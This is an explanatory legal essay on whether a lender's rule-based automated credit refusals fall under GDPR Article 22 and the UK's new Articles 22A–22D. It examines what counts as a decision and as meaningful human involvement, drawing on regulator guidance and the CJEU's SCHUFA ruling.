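# Rule design and human involvement in automated decisions under the GDPR

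## What Article 22 says, and where people stand in an automated decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), is the European Union's main law on personal data and has applied since May 2018. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data and is responsible for it. Article 22 limits when a controller may let a machine alone decide matters of some weight in a person's life, such as a loan, a job or a welfare benefit. Many systems that make these decisions apply conditions that the controller's staff wrote, but nobody looks at the individual case before the result takes effect. Whether Article 22 covers such a system depends on what the law counts as human involvement.

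*Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022), a review of more than 70 court rulings and regulators' documents, traces Article 22 to the French data protection act of 1978. That act barred automated decisions, public or private, that assessed human behaviour by profiling a person or defining their personality. In 1995 the EU put a similar rule into Article 15 of its Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor. That rule covered only processing intended to evaluate aspects of a person. Article 22 refers to automated processing "including profiling", where profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate, analyse or predict something about someone. A system can therefore come under Article 22 without profiling anybody, even if it only compares a figure with a limit.

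### The text

Article 22(1) gives individuals "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article therefore applies only when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are serious enough.

Article 22(2) lifts the restriction when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under Article 22(3), a controller that relies on contract or consent must protect the person's rights and interests, at least by letting the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, Article 22(2) requires that law to include suitable safeguards.

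Lawyers argued for years over the word "right" in Article 22(1). If individuals must exercise the right, a controller may automate freely until somebody objects. If the article is a prohibition, the controller needs one of the exceptions before its first automated decision. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna report that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, read it as a prohibition. The Court of Justice of the EU agreed in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Under EU law, a controller therefore cannot wait for a complaint before checking whether its decisions are solely automated.

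A controller whose decisions fall outside Article 22 does not need to rely on any of the three exceptions or provide human intervention under Article 22(3), but the rest of the GDPR still applies. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna describe cases in France and Sweden in which schools used live facial recognition to control entry or record attendance. The courts and authorities found this unlawful under other provisions, without analysing Article 22.

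### A lender and its rule

Suppose staff at a consumer lender write this rule: "refuse if monthly income is below 1,500 euros or two payments were missed in 24 months". Software applies it to each online application, and nobody at the lender reads the files. Within seconds, the software refuses an applicant who earns 1,480 euros and has never missed a payment. It lets through another who earns exactly 1,500 euros and has missed one payment.

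The condition about effects is easily met here. Recital 71 of the GDPR, part of the law's explanatory preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of what Article 22 is about. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists the same example in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The dispute is over the other two conditions, especially "solely", because many people are involved in the lender's process.

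| Person | What they do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Policy author | Picks income and missed payments as the criteria; sets the limits at 1,500 euros and two payments | Before any application arrives |
| Programmer | Turns the sentence into code | Before any application arrives |
| Tester | Runs sample applications and checks that the code follows the rule | Before launch, and again after changes |
| Data-entry clerk | Types in this applicant's income from a payslip | During the case, before the result |
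| Reviewer | Reads this applicant's file and can change the result | During the case, before the result takes effect |
| Complaints handler | Looks at the refusal again if the applicant asks | After the result |

The policy author, the programmer and the tester provide design-level involvement, which is human work on the system before it processes any case. Case-level involvement is human consideration of one identified person's case before the outcome takes effect. A reviewer would provide it, but this lender employs none. The clerk is harder to classify because he handles a named applicant's data before the outcome takes effect but does not consider whether that applicant should get the loan.

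The phrase "a person wrote the rule" is also incomplete, because several people usually write it. The policy author does not specify whether income means pay before or after tax, or whether a payment that arrives three days late counts as missed. The programmer has to choose, and that choice decides the case for an applicant close to the limit. Some of the people who write such a rule may not realise that they are making lending policy.

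### Two roles for a human being

Article 22 leaves room for people at two points, and much confusion comes from running them together.

The word "solely" implies one role for a person. If someone takes a real enough part in the decision, it no longer rests solely on automated processing and Article 22(1) does not apply. The article does not describe what this part involves, but the EDPB reads "solely" to mean that no human has meaningful involvement in the decision. "Meaningful human involvement" has become the usual term for participation that takes a decision outside Article 22(1). In the lender's process, no reviewer fills this role.

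The other role is to provide the human intervention that Article 22(3) expressly requires. This requirement applies only when a decision is solely automated and the contract or consent exception permits it. When an applicant asks for intervention, the lender's complaints handler looks at the case.

Everyday usage applies the term "human intervention" both to the involvement whose absence brings a decision under Article 22 and to a remedy that the individual can then claim. The Irish Data Protection Commission's public page, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes processing as automated where it is carried out "without human intervention", and a few lines later lists "the right to obtain human intervention" among the possible safeguards.

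The chance of a later human review does not count as human involvement in the original decision, because Article 22(3) applies to decisions that are already solely automated. If it did count, any controller that offered a review would fall outside Article 22 and would no longer have to offer one. So the lender cannot point to its complaints handler as proof that a human took part in the refusal.

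The policy author, the programmer and the tester fit neither description neatly, because they neither respond to a request nor consider a case. The argument for counting rule design as human involvement starts from an ambiguity in Article 22(1). The article does not explicitly say when the human contribution must come, and "based solely on" can be read narrowly or broadly. On a narrow reading, the phrase concerns the step at which the lender decides this applicant's case, which software performs alone. A broad reading covers everything the refusal is based on, including a limit of 1,500 euros that a person chose.

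### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Organisations often describe their arrangements in another vocabulary and speak of a "human in the loop". The GDPR does not use the term. It belongs to engineering and to AI policy, and its best-known European definition comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of advisers to the European Commission, which presented the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) on 8 April 2019. The guidelines are not binding law. They set seven requirements for AI systems, and under the heading *Human Agency and Oversight* the group distinguished three approaches to oversight:

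- Human-in-the-loop means that a person is able to intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The group added that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable.
- Human-on-the-loop means that people are able to intervene during the design cycle of the system and to monitor its operation.
- Human-in-command means that people are able to oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider social, economic, legal and ethical impact, and to decide when and how to use it. That includes a decision not to use it in a particular situation, or to keep the power to override its results.

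The lender has no human in the loop. It does have a human on the loop if the policy author revises the limits and watches the monthly refusal figures, and a human in command if a board decides whether to automate refusals. The lender could then truthfully say that its system operates under human oversight as the Expert Group defined it.

That statement would not answer the question under Article 22. The Expert Group was listing ways to govern a system, and it dealt with the right against solely automated decisions separately, as a matter of the user's autonomy, just before oversight. Its definitions don't equate being on the loop with being involved in a decision about one person. Even the in-the-loop definition is a poor match, since it requires only the capability to intervene, which an employee with a "stop" button has without ever looking at a file. Still, the guidelines treat intervention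 in the design cycle as human oversight, which gives some support to the idea that writing the rules is a way of controlling the outcome.

### Written rules and learned models

The lender's software is a rule-based system, which applies "if X, then Y" conditions that people wrote. Anyone with access to the code can trace the refusal of the applicant on 1,480 euros to a single condition, and can in principle find out who chose it and why.

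With a learned model, the lender would instead collect the records of, say, 50,000 past loans, each marked as repaid or not, and a training procedure would search for the combination of income, payment history and other data that best predicts repayment. The result is a formula, sometimes with millions of adjustable numbers, that turns a new application into a score. People still choose the records, decide what the model should predict, and test it, but the link between an income of 1,480 euros and a low score comes from the training procedure and the data rather than from a rule someone wrote.

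Both kinds can be called "AI". The Expert Group, as quoted in Revista IDEES, described AI systems as able to "either use symbolic rules or learn a numeric model". A single decision can also involve both. A lender may buy a learned score from a credit agency and have its staff write the rule "refuse if the score is below 600". An applicant who scores 590 is then refused under a threshold that staff chose, though no person wrote the rules that produced the score.

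Article 22 does not distinguish between hand-written rules and learned models, since "automated processing" covers both. The difference matters for the argument that designing a rule counts as human involvement. That argument is strongest where people wrote the whole path from input to outcome, and it weakens as more of that path is learned from training data. The lender's simple rule is therefore a controller's best case. If human authorship does not count there, it is hard to see how it could count for a learned model.

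### Two legal texts

Until recently, Article 22 was in substance the same in the EU and the United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR as domestic law (the UK GDPR) when it left the EU. Parliament then passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, which received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025 and contains new rules on automated decisions. According to the government's commencement plan for the *Data Use and Access Act 2025*, most of the Act's data protection provisions came into force on 5 February 2026. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2026) includes the rules on automated decisions among them.

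Those rules replace Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The amended British text is still titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), so a reader who looks up "Article 22 GDPR" can easily find the wrong jurisdiction's law. Article 22A puts the regulators' test into statute, so a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The other three articles set out the restrictions and safeguards and allow ministers to add detail.

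A lender that runs its rule in both Dublin and Belfast is now subject to two legal texts and two sets of courts. Court of Justice judgments given after 2020, including SCHUFA, do not bind UK courts, although those courts may take them into account. The UK also has separate guidance. The ICO updated its draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March 2026 and opened it to consultation. The guidance is intended to inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

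The EU's own text may change too. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states' governments agreed a position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, on 21 October 2026. Talks on the final law can begin once the European Parliament has adopted its own position, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026). Until the EU adopts a new law, the 2016 wording of Article 22 stands. A compromise draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would reword and renumber the article but keep the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so the difficulty about the lender would remain.

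### The question

A person wrote the lender's whole rule, but nobody looked at the applicant, so there are two views on whether the refusal rests solely on automated processing. The ICO's draft position for the UK is that human design work does not count as meaningful involvement, because it happens long before there is a case and cannot alter a specific outcome. The opposing view is that a person made the decision when the lender adopted the rule, and the software only carries it out.

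## Whether a system that applies a human's rule makes a decision

If a person made the decision when writing the lender's rule, the software may have nothing left to decide. Article 22's first condition, that there is a decision, would then not be met, and the lender would not need to argue about the word "solely". Neither the EU nor the UK text defines "decision". EU and UK regulators have interpreted the word differently, and the UK regulator has come close to accepting the lender's argument.

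### The payment-card rule

The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026, which concerns UK law only, broadly defines a decision as a conclusion or outcome that follows "consideration or analysis" and may influence what somebody does or engage a person's rights. The ICO narrows this definition by requiring some evaluation or analysis of personal information and excluding "just applying a rule that a human has already set". It says that where a person has fixed a simple rule in advance, the system may not be making a separate decision. In its example, a business chooses in advance which payment cards it takes, and the system accepts or rejects each card accordingly. The ICO concludes that the human made the decision.

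The draft contrasts this with a lettings platform whose system analyses a person's letting history, ratings from earlier landlords, payment behaviour and "behavioural signals", and then allows or prevents the lease. The ICO treats this as a decision because the outcome depends on a judgement about the person, for example that they present a higher risk.

These two examples differ in several ways. The card rule is simple, a human fixed it completely, and it depends on the card rather than on the customer's character or means. The ICO does not say which of these features keeps it outside the law. The lender's rule shares the first two features, since it is about as simple as a list of cards and people wrote all of it, but it sorts applicants by how likely they seem to repay.

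The ICO also adds to the statute by saying that the provisions apply when a controller uses a system "that is making a decision". Article 22(1) of the GDPR and Article 22A of the UK GDPR both refer to a decision "based solely on automated processing", and neither requires the machine to make the decision. Even if the lender's policy author decided to refuse the applicant who earns 1,480 euros, the refusal is still a decision that affects the applicant, and the next question is what it was based on.

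### Any choice with consequences

On 10 October 2024, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), took nearly the opposite view of EU law in its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*. It wrote that any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual is a decision. The Dutch state secretary for taxation had asked whether the automatic handling of tax returns needed further legislation. The AP replied in general terms, without investigating what the tax service did.

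The AP's main reason was the purpose of Article 22, which is to protect people against the particular risks of automated processing. Strict requirements about the form or content of a decision would not fit that purpose. The AP argued that, on a narrower reading, a computer could cause legal or other considerable effects for somebody without there being a "decision", and that person would have no protection. It also warned Dutch readers that the Dutch GDPR translates "decision" as *besluit*, which has a much narrower meaning in Dutch administrative law. The AP would have preferred an ordinary word for an act or a choice.

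This does not bring every trivial output under Article 22 because, according to the AP, the decision must also have legal effects or affect the person to a considerable degree.

In the tax example, software checks every income tax return against a set of selection rules. Many of these rules rest on general assumptions, for instance that first-time home buyers often make mistakes. A return that matches a rule may go to an official for a manual check. For the other returns, the system issues the assessment by itself, using the figures in the return and facts the tax service already holds.

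The AP saw two decisions here. Selecting or not selecting a return is a decision based on profiling, though it does not in itself change anybody's legal position. The assessment is a separate decision with a legal effect, since it fixes what the taxpayer owes. It involves no profiling, because it rests on figures that the taxpayer, an employer or a bank supplied and not on the risk profile. The AP nevertheless held that the prohibition in Article 22 applies to it in principle, because a computer produced it without human involvement. (Dutch law lifts the prohibition for such assessments, and that exemption is why the AP needed to know whether they involved profiling.)

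The AP used the purpose of a rule to distinguish profiling from the plain application of law. Suppose a system selects everyone above a certain amount. If its designers chose that amount because they assume that people above it usually present certain risks, the system is profiling. If the amount is the point at which a statutory rate applies, the system is not profiling, because it applies the law to an established fact and predicts nothing. The code may be identical in both cases. On the AP's reading, the reason for choosing the amount determines whether there is profiling but has no bearing on whether there is a decision.

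An older EU document supports the same view. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018), from the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, state that automated decisions can be made with or without profiling. As an example, the Working Party described a speeding fine based purely on speed camera evidence as automated decision-making that does not necessarily involve profiling. The fine would involve profiling if the authority monitored a person's driving over time and set the amount according to, for example, earlier offences.

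A speed limit is a very simple human rule, and the process does little more than compare a measurement with it. The Working Party's example makes sense only if applying such a rule is a decision. However, the Working Party was explaining profiling and did not discuss whether whoever set the limit might be the one who decides.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading court ruling on the word "decision" is *OQ v Land Hessen*, the SCHUFA case, which the CJEU decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a private company that informs its business partners about the creditworthiness of consumers. It calculates a score, which is the probability that a person will, for instance, repay a loan. To do this, it assigns the person to a group of people with comparable characteristics and assumes that they will behave similarly.

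A third party refused a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her her data and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions about contracts. After Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, she went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score is itself a solely automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

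SCHUFA and the lender both treat the automated step as something less than a decision. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision afterwards, whereas the lender argues that the policy author made it beforehand.

The CJEU noted that the GDPR does not define "decision" and that the wording of Article 22(1) covers acts with legal effects as well as acts that affect a person in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 adds that a decision "may include a measure" and gives the refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court concluded from this that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, in this case a probability about someone's ability to pay.

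The Court spent a single paragraph on whether the decision was based solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Court treated the condition as met. To assess the score's effects, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases where the score is insufficient. A score that plays such a "determining role" is therefore itself a decision under Article 22.

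The Court then considered the narrower reading, under which the score only prepares a decision that the bank takes. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic involved to OQ under Article 15(1)(h), the access right for automated decisions, because it would not have made the decision. The bank might have to explain it, but generally could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score. The Court called this a gap in legal protection and saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22.

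Lawyers have questioned how broadly the ruling applies. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog points out that the Court relied on the referring court's description for the decisive fact that lenders draw strongly on scores. The law firm Härting had already objected when the Court's Advocate General proposed this outcome. It noted that the European Parliament had wanted to cover decisions made "primarily" by automated means, but the GDPR did not include that wording. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a commentary by the German lawyer Thomas Helbing, adds that the Court never specified what "determining" means. A lender that treats the score as one factor among several, and has a person weigh them, may well fall outside the ruling.

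SCHUFA does not directly decide whether applying a hand-written rule is a decision. The scores in that case evaluated people statistically, so the Court did not have to consider a system that merely applies a human's rule. The Court's method still counts against the lender's argument in the EU. The Court looked for the act that in practice determines the outcome for a particular person, and it rejected an interpretation under which that person would lose their rights because the process was split between two parties. The lender's argument would create a similar gap within one company. The policy author's decision came before the applicant applied, and the refusal itself would not count as a decision, so the applicant would have no decision to contest or have explained under Article 22.

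### The cash machine of 1992

The idea that some mechanical refusals are too simple to regulate is older than the GDPR. It appears in the drafting history of Article 15 of the 1995 Directive, which Bygrave (2000) traced in *Minding the machine*, an early analysis of the article.

The Commission's first proposal, in 1990, covered decisions about a person that involved "an assessment of his conduct" and rested solely on the automatic processing of data "defining his profile or personality". The Commission wanted to protect a person's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to him, instead of being judged on his "data shadow". The amended proposal of 1992 covered decisions that adversely affected a person and rested solely on processing "defining a personality profile". The final text of 1995 dropped the word "adversely" and replaced "defining a personality profile" with "intended to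 evaluate certain personal aspects", such as creditworthiness or conduct.

In its commentary on the 1992 draft, which Bygrave quotes, the Commission discussed a customer who cannot get money from a cash dispenser because he has exceeded his credit limit. It considered this refusal to be outside the provision because the system "does not define a personality profile". The case closely resembles the ICO's payment cards, but the Commission gave a different reason. It did not suggest that the machine makes no decision, or that the bank's staff made the decision when they set the limit.

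Bygrave also separated the question of whether a decision is automated from whether it evaluates the person. He described the bank's refusal as a fully automated decision, but excluded it from the rule because finding an account empty does not evaluate the customer. He thought the result would be different if the bank refused on the basis of an automated analysis of payment history, since that evaluates creditworthiness in a more personal sense. He found it harder to classify decisions on retirement pensions where a system determines eligibility from income and assets alone. A Norwegian government report of 1997 had placed such decisions outside the rule, but Bygrave saw solid grounds for including them, because income and assets together form a rudimentary profile and give a reasonable indication of creditworthiness.

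Article 22(1) dropped the separate condition about evaluating personal aspects. According to Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, EU lawyers dispute whether the old limit survived anyway. In *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, Mendoza and Bygrave (2017) describe Article 22 as a limit on decisions based on profiling. Helbing derives a requirement of at least minimal evaluation from the phrase "evaluating personal aspects" in recital 71, so he places an entry system that merely matches a fingerprint outside the article. But he does not exempt simple "if-then" systems as such. The article does not depend on how complex the process is, so a cash machine or a billing program can make a decision.

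The AP and the Working Party have the stronger argument on the wording. "Including profiling" naturally means that profiling is one kind of automated processing among others, and recitals, as Thouvenin and colleagues note, help to explain a law but do not bind. Still, the narrower view has historical support, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on a solely automated decision that involves no evaluation of the person. The ICO's draft appears to apply a version of the cash-machine exception, but bases it on the meaning of "decision" rather than on a condition about profiles. It also adds the idea that the human who set the rule is the one who decides, which was not part of the Commission's reasoning.

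### Whether the author of a general rule decides anybody's case

Bygrave described a decision as the adoption of an attitude or stance towards a person, with some binding effect on whoever adopts it. He asked whether there can be a decision when no human appears to be present, as when a website's advertising changes automatically to suit each visitor. He preferred to answer yes, even though "decision" ordinarily suggests a mental act, either because the software's logical steps are close enough to human reasoning to count as a decision, or because the person responsible for programming the software is the human decision-maker.

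The lender also relies on the second of these reasons, but Bygrave used it for the opposite purpose. He argued that the programmer's role helps to show that there is a decision, and so brings the process within the law. He considered separately whether that role also means the decision is not "solely" automated. He rejected that argument because it would make every decision by a human-written program partly human, which would leave the provision without any practical effect.

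A more basic objection to treating the policy author as the person who decided is that a rule is general and abstract. It covers every future applicant, and its author need not know who any of them are. Helbing writes that a decision under Article 22 must relate to an individual case and that abstract, general rules are not sufficient. When the lender adopted its limit of 1,500 euros, it refused nobody. It took a position on the applicant with an income of 1,480 euros only when the software compared that figure with the limit and returned a refusal.

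Defenders of the lender can reply that the rule left nothing to decide. Whoever chose to refuse everyone below 1,500 euros has, in a sense, already refused each of them, and the software only identifies them. This is a fair description of responsibility, since the lender cannot blame the refusal on its computer and the policy author ought to answer for the limit. But it shows only that the outcome was predictable from the rule and the facts together. Somebody or something still has to establish the facts and apply the rule to them. Similarly, the legislature sets the tax rate and the tax service assesses the taxpayer. Nobody would say that parliament assessed her when it passed the statute, even if the statute left the tax service little choice.

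The reply works better when the instruction concerns a particular person. Suppose an employee reads a customer's file, decides that the lender should not lend to him again and enters his name on a block list. Months later the software rejects his application because of the entry. The software is carrying out a decision that a person made about this customer, though that decision may no longer have been current. The income rule involves no such human decision about an individual applicant.

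The Commission's 1992 remarks are also hard to reconcile with the lender's view. Bygrave quotes them as saying that the draft prohibited "the strict application by the user" of the system's results, where the user is the controller. One of the Commission's examples was an employer who rejects a job-seeker solely on the result of a computerised psychological evaluation. An employer who always does this is following their own rule, even if it is unwritten. The Commission saw the mechanical application of results as the problem, and did not suggest that a prior human choice to apply them mechanically would solve it.

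### The lender in Dublin and Belfast

The lender's Dublin business is subject to EU law. On the AP's reading, the software's refusal there is a decision because it is a choice with consequences for an individual. It is also profiling if the lender chose 1,500 euros because it assumes that people who earn less are more likely to default. If a statute instead forbade loans to anyone below that income, the refusal would no longer be profiling, but on the AP's reading it would still be a decision.

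The narrower academic readings lead to the same conclusion for this lender. Using an income limit as a proxy for the ability to repay evaluates a person's economic situation, and counting missed payments evaluates their reliability. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes both kinds of evaluation. The disagreement between EU lawyers matters for speeding fines and tax assessments but hardly at all for credit.

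German authorities have penalised lenders over refusals of this general kind. In May 2023 the Berlin authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank 300,000 euros, according to the database Enforcement Tracker, after an automated decision rejected a credit card application from a customer with a high income and good credit history. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000 Fine* (2025) describes a similar case, where a financial company's algorithms rejected creditworthy applicants without human oversight. In both cases the customers asked for reasons and received no adequate explanation.

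In Belfast, different sentences of the ICO's draft lead to different results. The software only applies a rule that a human has already set, which suggests that there is no decision. But it also analyses personal information to judge a person, as does the lettings platform, which analyses payment behaviour among other things. The draft's example of the refused online credit application also points towards a decision.

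The hardest case is the applicant on 1,480 euros, who has never missed a payment. The income limit alone caused this refusal, and it resembles a list of accepted cards more than the rule's other condition does. Another applicant, with an income of 2,000 euros and two missed payments, looks more like the tenant. It would be strange if the same software, running the same rule, made a decision about the second applicant but not the first. The ICO could avoid this result by adopting the AP's idea of looking at the purpose of a number. The shop doesn't use its card list to predict anything about its customers, but the lender uses both of its conditions to predict repayment, so both would involve evaluation. Relying on the card example would be a considerable risk for a lender in Belfast, because the example appears in only one paragraph of a draft.

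### Benefits, tax and the card example

The ICO gives other examples that are hard to reconcile with the one about payment cards. Its list of decisions with a legal effect includes approving or refusing a benefit, determining how much tax is due, and issuing a penalty or fine. In a separate example, a social security system automatically evaluates whether someone is entitled to a benefit and how much to pay, which the ICO treats as solely automated.

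The social security example is not a difficulty, because the ICO specifies that the system uses profiling. Tax is a harder case, because a system that calculates liability by applying statutory rates to declared income is, like the card system, applying rules that humans have already set. If applying such rules is not a decision, an automated tax calculation cannot be a "significant decision", and the taxpayer has none of the safeguards in the UK's Articles 22A to 22D when the calculation is wrong.

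It is logically possible that the ICO meant the list only to illustrate legal effects and assumed that there was a decision. But then the ICO's guidance on automated decisions would include an example whose most ordinary automated form the guidance does not cover.

Another possibility is that the word "simple" limits the exclusion to the simplest rules, since tax law is complicated and a list of cards is not. This would favour crude rules. A lender that refused everyone under 1,500 euros and looked at nothing else would be outside the UK provisions, while a competitor that also considered savings, rent and length of employment would be subject to them. The ICO would also have to say how many conditions a rule may have before it stops being simple.

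The most workable reading is that "analysis of personal information" includes working out a result from facts about a person's life, such as income, residence or payment record. Tax calculations, benefit entitlements and the lender's refusals are then all decisions, and the card list is not, because it depends only on the type of card the customer holds. This reading fits all of the ICO's examples, although it means that the phrase about applying a rule a human has already set cannot be taken at face value, since humans set tax rates too. Another reason to prefer it is that if writing the rule were enough to make the human the decision-maker, a controller with a rule-based system would fall outside the UK provisions. The ICO's separate statement that designing a system is not meaningful involvement would then never apply to that controller.

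The shop does not need the exception anyway. A customer whose card the system rejects can usually pay with another card or in cash, so the rejection has no effect comparable to losing a benefit or a loan. The rejection could well be a decision under the AP's broad definition, but it would still fall outside Article 22 because its effects are not significant enough.

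## What counts as meaningful human involvement, and when it must happen

On the better reading of both EU and UK law, the lender's refusal is a decision with effects serious enough for the restriction to apply. The lender can still argue that the refusal is not *solely* automated, because people designed the rule behind it. Neither law lists what a person must do for their involvement to count. Regulators wrote their tests with reviewers in mind, but a rule's author would pass some parts of them better than many reviewers would.

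### Authority, competence and the relevant data

EU authorities still start from the guidelines that the Article 29 Working Party revised in 2018. The Working Party warned that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data.

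These requirements exclude different people. A call-centre employee who must read out whatever the system returns has no authority. A manager who is allowed to overrule a score but does not know what it measures lacks competence. A qualified manager who approves every result without opening a file has not considered the data.

The Working Party asked for authority to change *the decision*, which the lender's policy author does not have. She understands the rule as well as anyone, and she can change thousands of future results by moving the limit of 1,500 euros. But she cannot change the refusal of the applicant on 1,480 euros, because she does not know that he has applied.

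It is harder for the policy author to take the relevant data into account. The Dutch authority, the AP, explains in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that these data can include facts the system does not process, such as those the person concerned could add. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee for clocking in later than colleagues, and an assessor quickly sees that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. The AP warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if assessors cannot consider such facts. The applicant on 1,480 euros may be about to return to full pay after parental leave. The policy author could have written an exception for parental leave, but she could not have weighed this applicant's circumstances because she never saw them.

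In its draft, the AP also says that controllers can generally organise meaningful human intervention well for rule-based systems, because these follow relatively simple "if X, then Y" steps. It evidently means that an assessor can understand such a system, and does not suggest that writing the rules counts as human intervention. The AP notes that developers and controllers make choices when they turn a policy into code, including which exceptions to provide for. The assessor's task is to depart from the result where those choices do not fit the case.

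### The ICO's criteria

The test in Article 22A of the UK GDPR is whether there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The words "the taking of the decision" make the lender's argument harder than it is under the EU GDPR. The EU phrase "based solely on" at least lets the lender point to everything the refusal rests on, including a limit that a person chose. The UK phrase refers to an act, so the lender would have to show that its policy author took part in that act.

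The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 sets out five criteria for the human involved. The table shows how they apply to the policy author and to a reviewer who reads the file before the lender sends a refusal.

| ICO criterion | Policy author | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses and reviews the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | No, because there is no decision yet to review | Yes |
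| Can influence the outcome | Yes, for all applicants at once, by choosing the limit | Yes, for this applicant |
| Has discretion and authority to alter the decision | Only over the rule | Yes, unless the lender forbids any departure from the rule |
| Has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Yes, probably better than anyone else | Depends on the training |
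| Takes into account the data and factors behind the decision | Chose the factors, but never sees the applicant's data | Yes, given time to read the file |

The policy author does well on influence and understanding but fails on review and on the applicant's own data. The ICO calls its list of criteria non-exhaustive and does not say whether doing well on one can make up for failing another. But it wants the human to apply the criteria "every time they make a decision about a person", which someone involved only at the design stage cannot do.

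For the same reason, the ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks. If the lender reads one refusal in 20, a human may be meaningfully involved in that one, but the other 19 remain solely automated.

According to the ICO, the provisions on significant automated decisions also apply if a human "only inputs the data" and the system does the rest. The word "only" leaves some room for argument, because a lender's clerk who has to judge whether irregular overtime counts as income makes a choice that may decide the outcome. The ICO does not discuss such a clerk, but under its criteria the clerk would need authority over the result, not just over one of the figures used to reach it.

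One of the ICO's examples is similar to the lender's situation. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a defined number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO finds meaningful human involvement because of the manager's review and decision. Somebody in the organisation presumably chose how many late arrivals trigger the flag, just as the policy author chose 1,500 euros, but the ICO gives that choice no weight.

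Controllers are the first to apply these criteria to their own systems, and they have a reason to be lenient. In its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO cites a survey in which 1% of UK businesses reported using automated decision-making in 2024. It notes that many organisations instead describe their systems as "decision support", and infers that many systems retain some human involvement. But the ICO's report on recruitment, published alongside the draft guidance, found that many employers called their tools decision support when in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement, according to a summary by the law firm Covington on its blog Inside Privacy.

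The five criteria come from a consultation draft and may change. The ICO (2026) closed the consultation on 29 May 2026, with final guidance and a revised impact assessment to follow. The statutory code of practice is separate and would carry more weight in court. Ministers can also specify by regulation under Article 22D what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement, so they could settle the status of rule design in the UK without waiting for a court.

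### What the timing argument proves

The ICO addresses the lender's argument directly. In its view, "merely designing or building an automated system does not count as meaningful human involvement", because designers do their work well before the system makes any decisions about real people, so that work "cannot directly influence or alter a specific outcome".

This is weak as a claim about cause and effect. If the policy author had set the limit at 1,450 euros, the applicant on 1,480 would have his loan. The limit is the only reason he was refused, and few reviewers have that much influence on a result. The ICO could point to the word "directly", since the author's choice reaches the applicant only through software. But a reviewer's choice often reaches the applicant that way too, when she clicks "refuse" and the system sends the letter.

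The length of time between the human's work and the decision cannot be decisive either. If the software applies a rule a minute after the rule's author adopts it, she has had no more to do with the applicant than if a year had passed. But a reviewer who studies an applicant's file in March may well be meaningfully involved in a refusal the lender sends in April, provided the facts have not changed.

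The ICO's own criteria provide a better argument. The person who writes a rule has no applicant to consider at the time, and nobody consults her when someone later applies, so she cannot change the result. Her choice determines that result, but she cannot respond to anything about the applicant. The timing of human involvement matters only because involvement before an application normally has these limits.

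The lender can contest part of this because its rule uses only two facts, income and missed payments. The rule's author could have gone through the combinations in advance and concluded that someone on 1,480 euros with no missed payments should not get a loan. In that sense, she did consider every fact about his case that the rule uses. This argument is somewhat convincing for such a small rule, but much less so for a rule with 30 conditions, whose author cannot foresee how they will combine.

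Even for the small rule, the reply does not meet the Working Party's test, because the relevant data can include facts that the rule ignores. Nor does it show that the author could have changed the result after the applicant applied. The lender would have a stronger case if the law made every fact outside the rule irrelevant, as it does for some tax and benefit decisions, because a reviewer would then have nothing else to consider.

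The word "merely" in the ICO's statement leaves room for a designer who also reads applications to be meaningfully involved in decisions on them, although the reading, not the design, would satisfy the criteria. Inside Privacy takes the ICO to mean that design does not count "in and of itself".

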